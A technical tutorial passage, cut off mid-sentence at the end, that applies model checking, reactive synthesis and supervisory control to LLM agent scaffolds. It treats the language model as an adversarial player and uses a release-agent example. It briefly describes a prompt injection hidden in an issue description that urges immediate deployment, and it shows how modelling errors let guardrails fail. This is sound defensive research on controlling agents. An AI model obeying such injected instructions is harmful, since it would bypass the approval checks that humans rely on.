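# Open-system model checking and reactive synthesis with a language model as the environment player

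## What it means for a scaffold to win against every model output

Open-system model checking and reactive synthesis are methods for ensuring that a program meets its requirements whatever its environment does. Model checking searches all the possible behaviours of an existing program for a violation. Reactive synthesis starts from the requirements alone and either constructs a program that meets them or proves that no such program exists. Engineers have mostly used both methods on systems such as circuits, communication protocols and device drivers. More recently, some researchers have applied them to AI agents, in which a large language model (a neural network that produces text) proposes the next action and ordinary software carries it out.

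The scaffold, which some authors call a "harness", is the ordinary software around the language model. We can apply the older methods of open-system model checking and reactive synthesis to it if we treat the language model as part of its environment. Nobody then has to verify a neural network, only whether the scaffold can meet its requirements even if the language model produces the worst possible output at every step.

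### One turn of an agent

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the agent loop with a few transition rules. The scaffold gives the language model a context, which contains the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier steps. The language model returns a string. The scaffold looks in that string for a tool call (the name of a tool plus its arguments), runs the tool, and adds both the call and the tool's output to the context for the next turn. A tool can be any function the scaffold exposes, such as one that looks up an order, issues a refund or deploys a release.

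In the simplest agents, the scaffold runs whatever call it finds in the language model's output. The scaffolds that matter here first decide whether to run the call, and until they do, the output is only a proposal. In *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI* (Gu and Zhu, 2026), the language model receives a refusal as an error and may propose again, which requires another inference call.

The running example shows why the decision to deploy belongs outside the language model. A release agent reads an issue description in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to deploy immediately. The developers may well have put "never deploy without approval" in the system prompt, but both instructions are in the same context window, and the language model has to weigh one against the other. A scaffold that keeps its own record of approvals decides from that record, without reading either instruction.

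### Closed and open systems

Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper, in *Module checking*, distinguish closed systems, whose state completely determines their behaviour, from open systems, which interact with an environment and whose behaviour depends on that interaction. A scaffold is open in this sense because, from the same state and with the same code, what it does next depends on the language model's output and what the tools return.

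A single imaginary opponent, the environment player, makes every choice the scaffold doesn't. Kupferman and Vardi, in *Module Checking Revisited*, say that each environment induces a different behaviour in an open system, and that all of these behaviours should satisfy the requirement. Godefroid, in *Reasoning about Abstract Open Systems with Generalized Module Checking*, describes the check as a game between the system and its environment, with a malicious intruder as one possible opponent.

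The usual alternative is to test. Kamath and colleagues ran agents without any guardrail through simulated retail and airline customer service, and the agents kept to the written policy 77.4% of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 83.7% with GPT-5. Newer language models may well do better, but any such figure, even 99.9%, covers only the outputs sampled in the test, from one language model, under prompts the testers thought of. Changing any of these can change the figure a great deal. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, put operating procedures for seven customer-service domains into the prompt and counted how often the agent correctly held back on tasks that the procedure forbids. The agent did so 94% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 45% with the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

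In the game, each model proposal that the scaffold can distinguish from the others is a separate branch. A proof that the scaffold wins must cover every branch, including those that no tester has seen a language model take.

### Runs, strategies and temporal logic

A run is the full sequence of proposals, decisions and tool results. The theory usually treats runs as infinite, with a finished task idling forever. A strategy is a rule that determines a player's next move from the history so far, and the scaffold's code is such a rule. Once the code is fixed, only the environment player's moves can vary, and the set of possible runs consists of those its different choices produce.

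A requirement sorts runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. The standard language for writing requirements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in the 1970s. An LTL formula is built from atomic propositions, such as "a refund is running now", which are true or false at each step. It combines them with "and", "or", "not" and temporal operators. $X\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds at the next step, $F\varphi$ that it holds eventually, and $G\varphi$ that it always holds. $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ means that $\psi$ holds at some point and $\varphi$ holds at every step until then. The weaker $\varphi\,W\,\psi$ is also true if $\psi$ never holds but $\varphi$ always does.

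Three requirements from the work on agents look like this in LTL:

- $(\neg\mathit{access})\;W\;\mathit{authenticated}$: the agent opens no order details before it has identified the customer (Kamath and colleagues). Safety.
- $G(\mathit{deployments} \le \mathit{approvals})$: the number of deployments never exceeds the number of approvals (Gu and Zhu). Safety. The atomic proposition here compares two counters that the scaffold keeps.
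- $G(\mathit{refund} \rightarrow F\,\mathit{confirmation})$: after every refund the agent eventually sends a confirmation (Xiao and colleagues). Liveness.

A safety requirement rules out something bad, and every violation shows after finitely many steps. In one of Kamath and colleagues' test cases, the agent disclosed a customer's order details without first establishing who was asking, and nothing later in the run can undo that violation. A liveness requirement requires something good to happen eventually, so no finite part of a run can show that it has been violated. A required confirmation that hasn't come after a thousand steps might still come at the next one. Xiao and colleagues, who work with a variant of LTL for finite runs, therefore leave such an obligation pending and settle it only when the session ends.

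This difference matters a lot to a scaffold because its main power is to reject model outputs, which can prevent something bad but can't by itself make something good happen.

### Realizable is more than satisfiable

A requirement $\varphi$ is realizable if some scaffold strategy meets it against every behaviour of the environment player. Writing $f$ for the scaffold's strategy and $e$ for the environment's behaviour:

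$$\exists f\;\; \forall e:\quad \mathrm{run}(f,e) \models \varphi$$

Such an $f$ is a winning controller. The order of the quantifiers matters because the same strategy must work for every environment, and at each step it can use only what has already happened. Suppose a requirement asks the scaffold to raise a flag exactly one turn before each refund proposal, and never otherwise. For any given sequence of proposals, the correct flags can be written down afterwards. But the scaffold must decide whether to raise each flag before the model's next output arrives, so no scaffold can meet the requirement against every sequence. The requirement therefore fails under this definition, although it would pass if the quantifiers were reversed.

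Satisfiability is a much weaker property. It holds if even one run meets the requirement, as though all the players were cooperating. Rodríguez, Gorostiaga and Sánchez, in *Counter Example Guided Reactive Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, note that synthesis becomes satisfiability when the system controls all the variables, so the two problems differ only because the environment controls some of them.

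The requirement "the release eventually goes live, and never before a human has approved it" is satisfiable, because the human can approve and the scaffold can then deploy. It is also unrealizable, because no scaffold can meet it when the environment plays a human who never answers. The scaffold can only wait forever, so that the release never goes live, or deploy without approval. Whoever writes the specification has to either weaken the requirement or state explicitly that the guarantee holds only if the human eventually approves.

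Requirements of this kind are common in the field's benchmarks. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) uses the 1,586 specifications from the LTL track of the 2025 reactive synthesis competition. The competition's metadata lists 458 of them as realizable, 419 as unrealizable and 709 as unknown. A benchmark collection isn't a sample of real projects, so the ratio shouldn't be given much weight, but it does suggest that a formula can easily seem sensible and still be unrealizable.

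The definition also separates two tasks. In the first, the scaffold $f$ is given, and the task is to check the "for all $e$" part. If the check fails, $f$ does not win, but another scaffold might. In the second, $f$ is unknown, and the task is to find one that wins. The second task generally takes more computation, but a negative answer shows that no scaffold can meet this requirement in this game.

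Both differ from most existing guardrails for agents, which enforce hand-written rules call by call and block the first call that breaks one. This works as long as every violation happens through a call that the scaffold can block. It fails for Gu and Zhu's release agent, because an incident may freeze all releases after a rollout has started, and the rollout can then go live during the freeze unless the scaffold can refuse a later step. The call that started the rollout broke no rule when it was made. Finding the problem in advance requires looking ahead through the environment's possible moves. Gu and Zhu did this by synthesis and found that safe deployment requires a step that the scaffold can still refuse after the rollout begins.

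### Two lines of descent

In 1957 the logician Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem, which is to construct a circuit that meets a given requirement relating an endless stream of inputs to an endless stream of outputs, for every possible input. Finkbeiner's *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* traces the work that followed. Büchi and Landweber solved the problem in 1969 by treating it as a game between system and environment, but the logic they used made the computation impractical. Linear temporal logic (LTL) reduced the computation needed, though it remained heavy, and Pnueli and Rosner's *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (1989) took up Church's problem for requirements in temporal logic. In control engineering, Ramadge and Wonham developed supervisory control during the 1980s, in which a supervisor watches the events a plant generates and can disable some of them. *Supervisory control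 synthesis for multilevel DES with local buses* (Baubekova, Goorden and colleagues, 2025) lists what the supervisor has to achieve: it meets the requirements, restricts only events within its control, always leaves a way to finish, and forbids no more than necessary. This list is quite close to a description of a scaffold that refuses tool calls.

*Supervisory control and reactive synthesis* (Ehlers, Lafortune and colleagues, 2017) formally connects the two fields and notes that their communities worked largely separately. The fields differ in how they treat liveness, which bears directly on agents. According to *On the relation between reactive synthesis and supervisory control of non-terminating processes* (Schmuck, Moor and Majumdar, 2019), classic supervisory control enforces safety and preserves whatever liveness the plant already has, while producing liveness is a large part of the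 challenge in reactive synthesis. Both approaches have been applied to language models. Gu and Zhu build on Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control, and *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez) uses reactive synthesis to correct the commands that a language model gives to a simulated four-legged robot.

### Why the size of the language model doesn't matter, and what that costs

The game graph is the finite set of abstract states and moves on which the two sides play. Where it is the language model's turn, the graph has one outgoing edge for each kind of proposal that the scaffold distinguishes. The graph contains no neural network and no probabilities, and nothing in it depends on the model's parameter count, training data or context length. Replacing the model with one a thousand times larger that has the same tools therefore leaves the game unchanged. If the scaffold wins the game, that result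 holds for any other language model with the same tools, whereas a test result applies only to the model tested.

So the amount of computation depends on the game graph and the requirement, and it can be considerable. Gu and Zhu represent approvals, budgets and other facts as typed marks in a Petri net, a kind of diagram in which actions consume and produce marks. Writing out all the types can make the net exponentially larger, and the number of reachable states can be exponentially larger than that. They keep the model finite by describing things coarsely. For example, they can represent an email by its class and leave out its text.

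Because the environment player can choose any output, the proof can't use anything the language model does reliably well. The scaffold must also win against a language model that never proposes anything, or one that repeats the same refused call forever. Suppose a confirmation must follow each refund, and only the language model can write it. The scaffold can then be sure of meeting the requirement only by refusing every refund, even if the actual language model sends the confirmation 999 times out of 1,000. If some refund must also eventually go out, no controller wins. A scaffold that refuses every proposal will often satisfy safety requirements too, so a proof of safety alone gives no reason to think that any task gets done.

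The guarantee also doesn't account for distinctions that the game graph leaves out. For example, Gu and Zhu say that their method doesn't catch a permitted call that carries a secret in its arguments.

A scaffold can use some knowledge of the language model without weakening the proof. Gu and Zhu estimate how likely the model is to propose each action, then use the estimate to choose, from the safe ways of refusing, one that wastes as few inference calls as possible. The estimate can only add refusals to a controller that was already safe, so a wrong estimate may waste more calls than necessary but doesn't affect the safety guarantee.

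## Writing the scaffold, the language model and the tools as a game

To check or compute a scaffold, someone must first write the game graph. This means deciding which facts the scaffold keeps, how it sorts the language model's text into a finite number of proposals, which player owns each move, and who moves first. A mistake in any of these choices carries over into the proof.

The example is a small release agent, simplified from one that Gu and Zhu study. Their agent plans a patch, tests and scans it, asks a human for a review and then rolls it out. Its variants have between 27 and 32 reachable states. The small version has seven reachable states because it keeps only the rollout and the freeze.

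### Which facts to keep

The state must include every fact that the requirement or the available moves depend on. The requirement here is that no release goes live after an incident has frozen releases. It seems enough to record how far the release has progressed and whether releases are frozen.

They aren't quite enough. Suppose a release goes live on Monday and an incident freezes releases on Tuesday. The two facts now read "live" and "frozen". They read the same if the incident came first and the rollout finished during the freeze, yet only this second run breaks the requirement. The game graph therefore needs a separate state for it:

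- I: idle
- F: idle, with releases frozen
- R: rolling out
- RF: rolling out during a freeze
- L: live
- E: handed to a human
- BAD: gone live after a freeze

Play stays forever in L, E or BAD once it gets there, because nothing that happens later changes whether the run met the requirement.

How the scaffold stores an approval also affects how many deployments it authorizes. Gu and Zhu distinguish conditions that an action only tests from conditions that it uses up. If the scaffold stores an approval as a yes/no flag, deploying leaves the flag set, so one approval authorizes any number of deployments. If the scaffold stores a count and each deployment lowers it by one, a second deployment needs a second approval. But a finite graph can't represent an unbounded count, so the modeller has to fix a maximum number of unused approvals in advance. An approval can also carry a hash of the artifact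 that the human approved, which stops the agent from using it for a different patch, though each additional hash enlarges the graph.

### Turning free text into proposals

The language model can output any string, but the game graph has only a few branches, so the scaffold needs an interface that maps strings to branches. In Gu and Zhu's design, this interface takes the string and the current state and returns either one action or $\bot$, which means that the string names no action. For the small release agent, it can return *start*, *escalate* or $\bot$.

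The interface must map every string to one of the language model's own actions. Ordinary prose, malformed calls, calls to tools that don't exist and forged events all become $\bot$. For example, if the language model writes that the reviewer has approved the patch, the interface doesn't record an approval. A proof with three branches can therefore cover an unlimited number of strings, including strings that an attacker wrote.

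A well-formed proposal can still be invalid in the current state, such as *start* during a rollout. The scaffold rejects it and the state doesn't change, so in the game it has the same effect as proposing nothing.

The modeller should treat two calls to the same tool as separate proposals if the difference in their arguments affects the requirement. For example, deploying to a test server should be separate from deploying to production, but calls that differ only in the wording of a release note can share a proposal. A separate validator can check details that the graph leaves out, such as whether a recipient is on an allowlist. Gu and Zhu include such a validator but don't analyse it, so their proof doesn't show how well it works. If the language model puts several tool calls in one output, the scaffold has to handle them one at a time, because running the first may change whether it should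 allow the second.

### Who owns each move

Gu and Zhu let the scaffold refuse the agent's own tool calls, messages and memory writes. It can't refuse tool results, incoming messages, incidents or human decisions. Applied to the small release agent, this gives the following moves:

| Move | From → to | Can the scaffold refuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| *start* | I → R, F → RF | yes |
| *escalate* | I → E, F → E | yes |
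| *incident* | I → F, R → RF | no |
| *completion* | R → L, RF → BAD | no |

The language model may also propose nothing, which leaves the state unchanged. In Gu and Zhu's version, a freeze itself makes *start* impossible, but here the scaffold has to reject it.

*Completion* is the move that modellers are most likely to assign to the wrong player. The deployment infrastructure completes a rollout without asking the scaffold again, but completion can look like part of the agent's action because the agent requested the rollout. Gu and Zhu call an assignment "honest" if it treats completion as uncontrollable. Assigning a move to the wrong player produces a controller that nobody can build. For example, some of their variants let the supervisor refuse the human review, and the computed supervisor then stays safe by disabling the reviewer's approval. A real scaffold cannot stop a person from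 approving.

With the states as atomic propositions, the requirement is

$$G\,\neg\mathrm{BAD}.$$

Some tools expect formulas about events. Gagliardi, Braberman and Uchitel (2025), in *Scaling GR(1) Synthesis via a Compositional Framework for LTL Discrete Event Control*, write their goals this way (GR(1) is a class of LTL formulas for which synthesis is comparatively cheap). In events, the same requirement is

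$$G(\mathit{incident} \rightarrow G\,\neg\mathit{completion}).$$

This version doesn't need a BAD state in the graph. The formula covers incidents instead, so the synthesis tool still has to track whether one has occurred.

### Who moves first

A player who sees the opponent's move before answering has an advantage. In reactive synthesis, a system that reads the current input before choosing its output is a Mealy machine, and one that must choose its output before seeing that input is a Moore machine.

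*Experimental Aspects of Synthesis* (2011) illustrates the difference with the formula $G(r \leftrightarrow g)$, where the environment controls $r$ and the system controls $g$. For an agent, let $r$ mean "the language model proposes a deployment on this turn" and $g$ mean "the scaffold answers this turn with a refusal". Under this formula, the scaffold must refuse every proposed deployment and nothing else.

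- Mealy: the scaffold reads the proposal and refuses exactly when it is a deployment. The requirement is realizable.
- Moore: if the scaffold has committed to refusing, the language model proposes something harmless, and if it has committed to allowing, the language model proposes a deployment. The requirement is unrealizable.

A Moore scaffold could meet the delayed version $G(r \leftrightarrow X g)$, because its outputs can react to earlier inputs. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) describes these outputs as "delayed" with respect to the inputs. But by the time the refusal arrives, the deployment has already run. A strategy that wins when the scaffold commits first also wins when the scaffold answers second, since the scaffold can ignore the extra information. More requirements are therefore realizable in the Mealy order, as *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) notes.

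A scaffold that filters tool calls responds after the language model proposes them, so Mealy is the right choice for its decisions about proposals. But it chooses which tools to offer before the language model writes anything, and it runs a call before it receives the result. No scaffold can follow the rule "start only those rollouts that no incident will interrupt", for example, because the incident comes after the decision. A sound encoding gives the scaffold the proposal before it responds, and the tool's result only in a later round.

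Synthesis tools treat the order of moves as a setting. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (2026) solves Mealy and Moore games on the same structure, placing the input variables before the output variables for Mealy and after them for Moore. *A Compositional Framework for On-the-Fly LTLf Synthesis* (2025) makes the order part of the specification, along with the formula and the division of variables between the players. *On-the-fly Synthesis for LTL over Finite Traces* (2024) does the same and calls the orders "environment-first" (Mealy) and "system-first" (Moore). Its main text covers only the system-first case, whereas *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* covers only Mealy games, so it isn't safe to rely on a default. A tool set to Moore will report that an ordinary filtering requirement is unrealizable. If it is set to Mealy, it may return a controller that picks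 the list of available tools too late, after reading the proposal.

### Two encodings of the same game

In reactive synthesis the proposal is an input. Each round of the release game has one input $x$, which is *start*, *escalate*, $\bot$, *incident* or *completion*, and one output $a$, which is *allow*, *refuse* or, if the scaffold has that power, *replace* (run a different action from the one proposed). The rules of the game become formulas. Three of them are:

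$$G\big(I \wedge x{=}\mathit{start} \wedge a{=}\mathit{allow} \rightarrow X\,R\big)$$

$$G\big(I \wedge x{=}\mathit{start} \wedge a{=}\mathit{refuse} \rightarrow X\,I\big)$$

$$G\big(R \wedge x{=}\mathit{incident} \rightarrow X\,RF\big)$$

The scaffold's output $a$ doesn't appear in the third rule, so the incident happens whatever the scaffold answers. In this encoding, calling an event uncontrollable means only that it doesn't depend on the scaffold's answer.

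Supervisory control starts from a "plant", an automaton containing everything that could happen without a controller. The modeller divides its events into controllable and uncontrollable ones. A supervisor assigns to each state (or history) the set of events it allows, which must include every uncontrollable event. For instance, a supervisor that disables *start* in state I still allows *escalate*, *incident* and *completion* there, although *completion* can't occur until a rollout is under way. In the version Gagliardi and colleagues use, the plant consists of several small automata that synchronize on shared events. A controller must not disable uncontrollable events, must avoid deadlock and must make every infinite run satisfy an LTL goal.

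| | Reactive synthesis | Supervisory control |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | input | refusable ("controllable") event |
| Scaffold's decision | output: allow, refuse or replace | set of allowed events |
| Tool result, incident, human decision | input | uncontrollable event, always allowed |
| Rules of the game | formulas or a game graph | one or more automata |
| Order of play | fixed turns | no turns |

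The two can be translated into each other, and Schmuck and colleagues identify conditions under which the methods of one field solve the problems of the other. The translation is simple for a scaffold that can only allow or refuse. In any state, specifying its answer to every possible proposal is the same as specifying the set of events it allows.

Not every published translation suits an agent. *ω-nonblocking supervisory control of discrete-event systems with infinite behavior* (2021) describes one with two variables. The first holds the event the system chooses, and the second holds either an uncontrollable event the environment chooses or no event. The resulting controller enables at most one controllable event in each state, so it usually forbids more than necessary. If two actions are harmless in some state and the controller enables only one, it will needlessly refuse a language model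 that proposes the other. A more serious problem is that no player represents the language model. The translation assumes that the event the system chooses will happen unless the environment acts instead, but the language model may never propose that event.

The form of the translation also affects how well a synthesis tool performs. Gagliardi and colleagues translated supervisory control problems for two reactive synthesis tools, Strix and Spectra. One translation kept the plant's automata separate and wrote out the rules for combining them, and the other combined them first. Strix consistently did better with the combined plant, and Spectra with the separate automata. They also manually translated a reactive synthesis problem about a moving obstacle into a supervisory control problem, and had to add automata to reproduce the turns.

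### The trap in the word "controllable"

A controllable event is one that the supervisor can disable, but not necessarily one that it can make happen. In traditional supervisory control, as *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) describes it, the supervisor decides which events are allowed and the plant remains "spontaneous" in choosing among them. In an agent, the language model does much of that choosing.

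In the release agent, *escalate* is "controllable" only in the sense that the scaffold can refuse it, so "refusable" is a better word. The scaffold can't make the language model propose *escalate*, and a frozen release may therefore never reach a human. In state F, the language model can keep proposing *start*, or propose nothing, and the run stays in F forever.

The theory has a separate term, "forcible", for events that a supervisor can cause. Tong and Cai give the example of an emergency shutdown, which has to preempt all other events, including uncontrollable ones. A scaffold can force a few actions in a similar way. It can page an engineer without waiting for the language model to suggest it, and in the reactive encoding this is the *replace* answer.

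Adding *replace* changes which requirements are realizable. Suppose the release agent must also finish, so that the requirement becomes $G\,\neg\mathrm{BAD} \wedge F(L \vee E)$. A scaffold that can only allow and refuse cannot guarantee this, because the language model may never propose anything. A scaffold that can replace an empty proposal with *escalate* wins by handing every release to a human at the first opportunity, although the resulting agent is not very useful. The modeller should still be careful about preemption, because paging an engineer during a rollout doesn't stop the rollout.

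### Turns and races

Gagliardi and colleagues also point out that reactive synthesis assumes the players take turns, while supervisory control has no turns. In reactive synthesis, each player can change all the variables it controls on its turn. In supervisory control, the environment may act first every time both players could act.

Adding a *cancel* action that takes the release agent from RF back to F shows why this matters. If the players strictly alternate, the incident uses up the environment's turn, the scaffold cancels the rollout on its turn, and BAD never happens. Without turns, *completion* can come immediately after *incident*, before the scaffold acts. Gu and Zhu's one-phase agent has an abort action of this kind, and completion can still happen before the abort. A scaffold can therefore be proved correct under strict alternation and still fail whenever the last part of a rollout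 is fast.

Agents have both kinds of interaction. The language model and the scaffold take turns, since no call runs until the scaffold has answered, but incidents and completions can happen at any time. The encoding above can represent both because each round contains either one proposal or one outside event, and the environment player chooses which, so two outside events can occur with no decision in between. Gu and Zhu define their rounds in the same way. They also require that an allowed action takes effect together with the scaffold's record of it. Otherwise an incident could occur after the scaffold has checked for a freeze and before the rollout starts.

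### How modelling errors show

A solver can be entirely correct about a game that doesn't match the real system. How easily anyone notices depends on the error.

A common modelling error is to leave out a tool outcome. Shih, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroSymbolic Robustness Analysis for Discrete Systems with Respect to Transition Deviations*, represent such errors as transitions missing from the plant. In their smallest case, a machine feeds a buffer that holds one part, and the supervisor admits a new part only after the buffer has been unloaded. The plant model assumes that unloading always works. When they added a transition in which the part stays in the buffer, the supervisor still treated the unloading as successful and admitted another part, and the buffer overflowed. They had asked GPT-5.2 to list the physically plausible missing transitions. It listed 18, and the supervisor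 stayed safe with 15 of them added at once. This check is useful, but it covers only the faults that the language model listed.

The same kind of error can occur in an agent when a deployment call times out after the server has accepted it. If the game graph contains only success and failure, the scaffold may record a failure and allow a second deployment. Gu and Zhu's scaffold can catch some missing outcomes, because it stops allowing actions and calls a human when it observes an event for which the current state has no move. It can't catch an unexpected outcome that looks like an expected one, as the failed unloading did. If the modeller isn't sure whether a tool can fail in some way, including the failure is safer. An extra environment move can't make a losing scaffold win, though it may make the scaffold lose a game that it would win in reality.

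Agents can each make a correct decision and still break a shared limit if none of them sees a relevant fact. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) gives the example of two agents that share a budget of $100,000. One may spend $45,000 and the other $60,000, and each sees only its own part of the state. Both purchases pass their local checks, but together they exceed the budget by $5,000. The missing fact is the total, so the scaffold has to record it and use it in checking every spending decision.

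In the release agent, the missing fact would be whether the incident came before or after the completion. Without it, L followed by an incident and BAD become one state. If the modeller counts this merged state as a violation, every live release is one incident away from breaking the requirement, and the solver reports that no scaffold can safely deploy anything. This is correct for this agent, because an incident and then the completion can follow any *start*. But the solver would wrongly report the same for a rollout that finishes the moment it starts, before an incident can occur. Such a false alarm at least makes people recheck the graph. If the modeller counts the merged state as harmless, the proof succeeds even for a scaffold that allows everything.

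Mapping two different calls to one move is probably the hardest error to spot from inside the scaffold. Gu and Zhu describe an interface that maps a call deleting the production database to the move for deleting the staging copy. The scaffold checks the staging move, finds it permitted and runs the call. It then logs a permitted staging deletion and still records the state as safe. Only a comparison with the database itself would reveal the error. Keeping the graph finite depends on merging calls, but a merged move has to carry the worst consequences of any call in it. A single "delete a database" move would therefore have to count as deleting production.

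## Checking a scaffold that already exists

Developers usually have some rules in place before anyone tries to prove anything about them. An obvious rule for the release agent is "refuse *start* while releases are frozen". A scaffold with this rule allows *start* in state I, refuses it in state F and always allows *escalate*.

It still allows the failure described earlier, in which an incident interrupts a rollout that has already started and the release goes live during the freeze. A person can find this run by hand in a graph with seven states. A model checker automatically finds such runs in much larger graphs, or proves that none exist.

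### Searching for a bad run

The checker needs the requirement as an automaton that reads events and tracks only the history relevant to the requirement. For $G(\mathit{incident} \rightarrow G\,\neg\mathit{completion})$, three states are enough: 0 (no incident so far), 1 (an incident has occurred) and 2 (a completion has followed an incident, which is a violation). The game graph then doesn't need its BAD state, which leaves it with six states. *Completion* now leads from RF to L, as it does from R.

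The checker then runs the scaffold and the automaton side by side. Each position in this "product" is a pair, such as (R, 0) for a rollout with no incident so far. The search starts at (I, 0) and moves outwards one step at a time:

- One step away are (R, 0) through *start*, (E, 0) through *escalate* and (F, 1) through *incident*.
- Two steps away are (RF, 1), where an incident has interrupted the rollout, (L, 0), where the rollout has finished normally, and (E, 1), where a human has taken over after a freeze.
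- Three steps away is (L, 2), which *completion* reaches from (RF, 1). This is the violation.

Refused, empty and invalid proposals leave the pair unchanged, so they add nothing to the search. The checker visits eight of the 18 possible pairs and records how it reached each one. Following these records back from (L, 2) gives the run *start*, *incident*, *completion*. No bad run is shorter, because the checker examines shorter runs first.

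If the scaffold refuses every *start*, the same search reaches only (I, 0), (E, 0), (F, 1) and (E, 1). None of these is a violation, so this scaffold meets the requirement with every language model.

A liveness requirement needs a different search, since no single position violates it. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) outlines the standard method. The checker builds an automaton that accepts the infinite runs violating the requirement, forms the product of the graph and the automaton, and looks for a reachable loop that the automaton accepts. For example, the scaffold that refuses every *start* violates $F(L \vee E)$, the requirement that the release is eventually live or with a human. The loop is a single step, because the language model can stay in state I forever by proposing nothing. The method's running time grows linearly with the size of the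 graph and exponentially with the length of the formula, which is usually tolerable because people write short formulas.

### When letting the language model choose freely is enough

In these searches, the language model could propose anything at any turn. Actual language models are more limited. One may never propose *escalate*, and another may propose it only when the issue description contains certain words. It isn't obvious that one search covers all such models.

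To see why it does, we can unwind the game graph into a tree whose branches are all the possible runs. *New results on pushdown module checking with imperfect information* (Bozzelli, 2011) uses the term "maximal environment" for an environment that never rules out any of its moves, and so produces the full tree. Any other environment cuts off some branches. This can remove runs but can't add any, so if every run in the full tree meets the requirement, every run in the smaller tree does too.

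For a fixed scaffold and an LTL requirement, one ordinary model check that allows the language model any choice covers every language model. The result holds however much information the language model has about the scaffold's records, because even an attacker with perfect information can only produce runs in the full tree.

### When it isn't enough

The scaffold that refuses every *start* is safe, but its developers may also want to check that a release never gets stuck, meaning that a finished state (L or E) always stays reachable. LTL can't express this requirement because it describes single runs, and the requirement concerns which continuations are possible at each point.

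Computation tree logic (CTL) can express it. CTL puts a quantifier in front of each temporal operator, either A for "on all runs from here" or E for "on some run from here". The requirement becomes

$$\mathrm{AG}\;\mathrm{EF}\;\mathit{finished}.$$

(The quantifier E is unrelated to the state E.) This requirement holds on the full tree because the scaffold can only be in I, F or E, and *escalate* leads from both I and F to E.

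Now suppose that the environment always proposes nothing and that no incident occurs. The tree shrinks to a single run that stays in I forever, so no finished state is reachable and the requirement fails, although the scaffold's code hasn't changed. Removing branches can't violate a requirement that concerns all runs, but it can remove the one run that an "on some run" condition depends on.

Module checking deals with this by checking every such tree. In Bozzelli and Murano's *On the Complexity of ATL and ATL\* Module Checking* (2017), each state belongs either to the system or to the environment. All moves stay open in a system state, while in an environment state any nonempty subset of the moves may stay open, and that subset can depend on the whole history. A system passes if every resulting tree meets the requirement. If it fails, some environment breaks the requirement, though others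 may meet it. For example, an environment that proposes *escalate* at every turn would meet this requirement.

Which check to use depends on what the developers want to know. The ordinary check of $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{EF}\,\mathit{finished}$ shows that the scaffold always leaves some way to finish, a property known in supervisory control as nonblocking. Module checking also requires that no environment can remove every way to finish. In this example, once the scaffold's code is fixed, the environment makes every remaining choice, so it can cut the tree down to any single run. The module check therefore passes only if every run finishes, which ordinary model checking can test directly.

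Module checking adds something new when the environment doesn't control all the branching. For example, the modeller could treat the possible results of a test suite as system moves that no environment can block. The same formula would then mean that whatever the language model proposes, some test result still leads to a finish.

### What each player can force

The CTL quantifiers don't refer to particular players. Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), which Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced, replaces them with quantifiers that name a group of players. The formula $\langle\!\langle A\rangle\!\rangle\varphi$ means that the players in group $A$ have a joint strategy that ensures $\varphi$ whatever the other players do. To use ATL here, we have to split the environment player into the language model (LM below) and the outside world, which contains the tools, the incidents and the humans.

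We also have to go back to the game graph in which the scaffold can still either allow or refuse each proposal. An ATL formula on that graph describes what some scaffold could do, and three examples from state I show the range:

$$\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}\rangle\!\rangle\, G\,\neg\mathrm{BAD}$$

The scaffold alone can prevent a release from going live after a freeze, because it can refuse every *start*. With only the scaffold in the brackets, the formula means the same as "realizable".

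$$\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}, \mathit{LM}\rangle\!\rangle\, (\neg\mathrm{BAD}\;U\;\mathit{finished})$$

Together, the scaffold and the language model can also finish without a violation. The language model proposes *escalate* at its next turn, and the scaffold allows it. This works even if an incident comes first, because *escalate* also works in state F. A scaffold that can only allow or refuse proposals can't do this alone. Even together, the two can't ensure that the release goes live, because an incident can interrupt any rollout.

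$$\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}\rangle\!\rangle\, G\;\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}, \mathit{LM}\rangle\!\rangle\, F\,\mathit{finished}$$

The scaffold alone can keep the release in states from which the scaffold and the language model could still finish, but only because the scaffold can refuse every *start*. During a rollout, finishing depends on the deployment infrastructure, which neither of them controls. The formula also rules out BAD, since no path leads from BAD to a finished state.

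This nested formula is arguably closer to what a developer wants than the CTL requirement was. It allows runs on which the language model never finishes, as long as the scaffold never makes it impossible for the model to finish. CTL can express only the two extremes, the empty group ("on all runs") and the group of all players ("on some run"). $\mathrm{AG}\,\mathrm{EF}\,\mathit{finished}$ can therefore hold even if the model can finish only when the deployment infrastructure also cooperates.

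ATL requires every temporal operator to directly follow a group. The more general ATL\* drops this restriction, so a formula can require one strategy to meet several goals at once, as in $\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}, \mathit{LM}\rangle\!\rangle(G\,\neg\mathrm{BAD} \wedge F\,\mathit{finished})$. CTL\* extends CTL in the same way.

### Changing strategy partway through a formula

Bozzelli and Murano recount a proof that module checking is not a special case of checking ATL. The proof points out two differences between them. Researchers had commonly believed otherwise for years, and work on module checking faded as a result.

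In module checking, an environment can't revoke its choices. If a language model never proposes anything, that choice still holds when the checker evaluates the inner "on some run", so the requirement that a finished state stays reachable fails. In ATL, however, the players choose again at each new pair of brackets. The formula $\langle\!\langle \mathit{scaffold}, \mathit{LM}\rangle\!\rangle F\,\mathit{finished}$ is true in state I even after a thousand empty proposals, because the language model could propose *escalate* next.

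The other difference is that an environment in module checking can leave several moves open at once, whereas a strategy in ATL picks exactly one.

The freedom to choose again can mislead anyone who reads a nested ATL formula as a description of a program. Write *rolling* for "a rollout is under way" and consider

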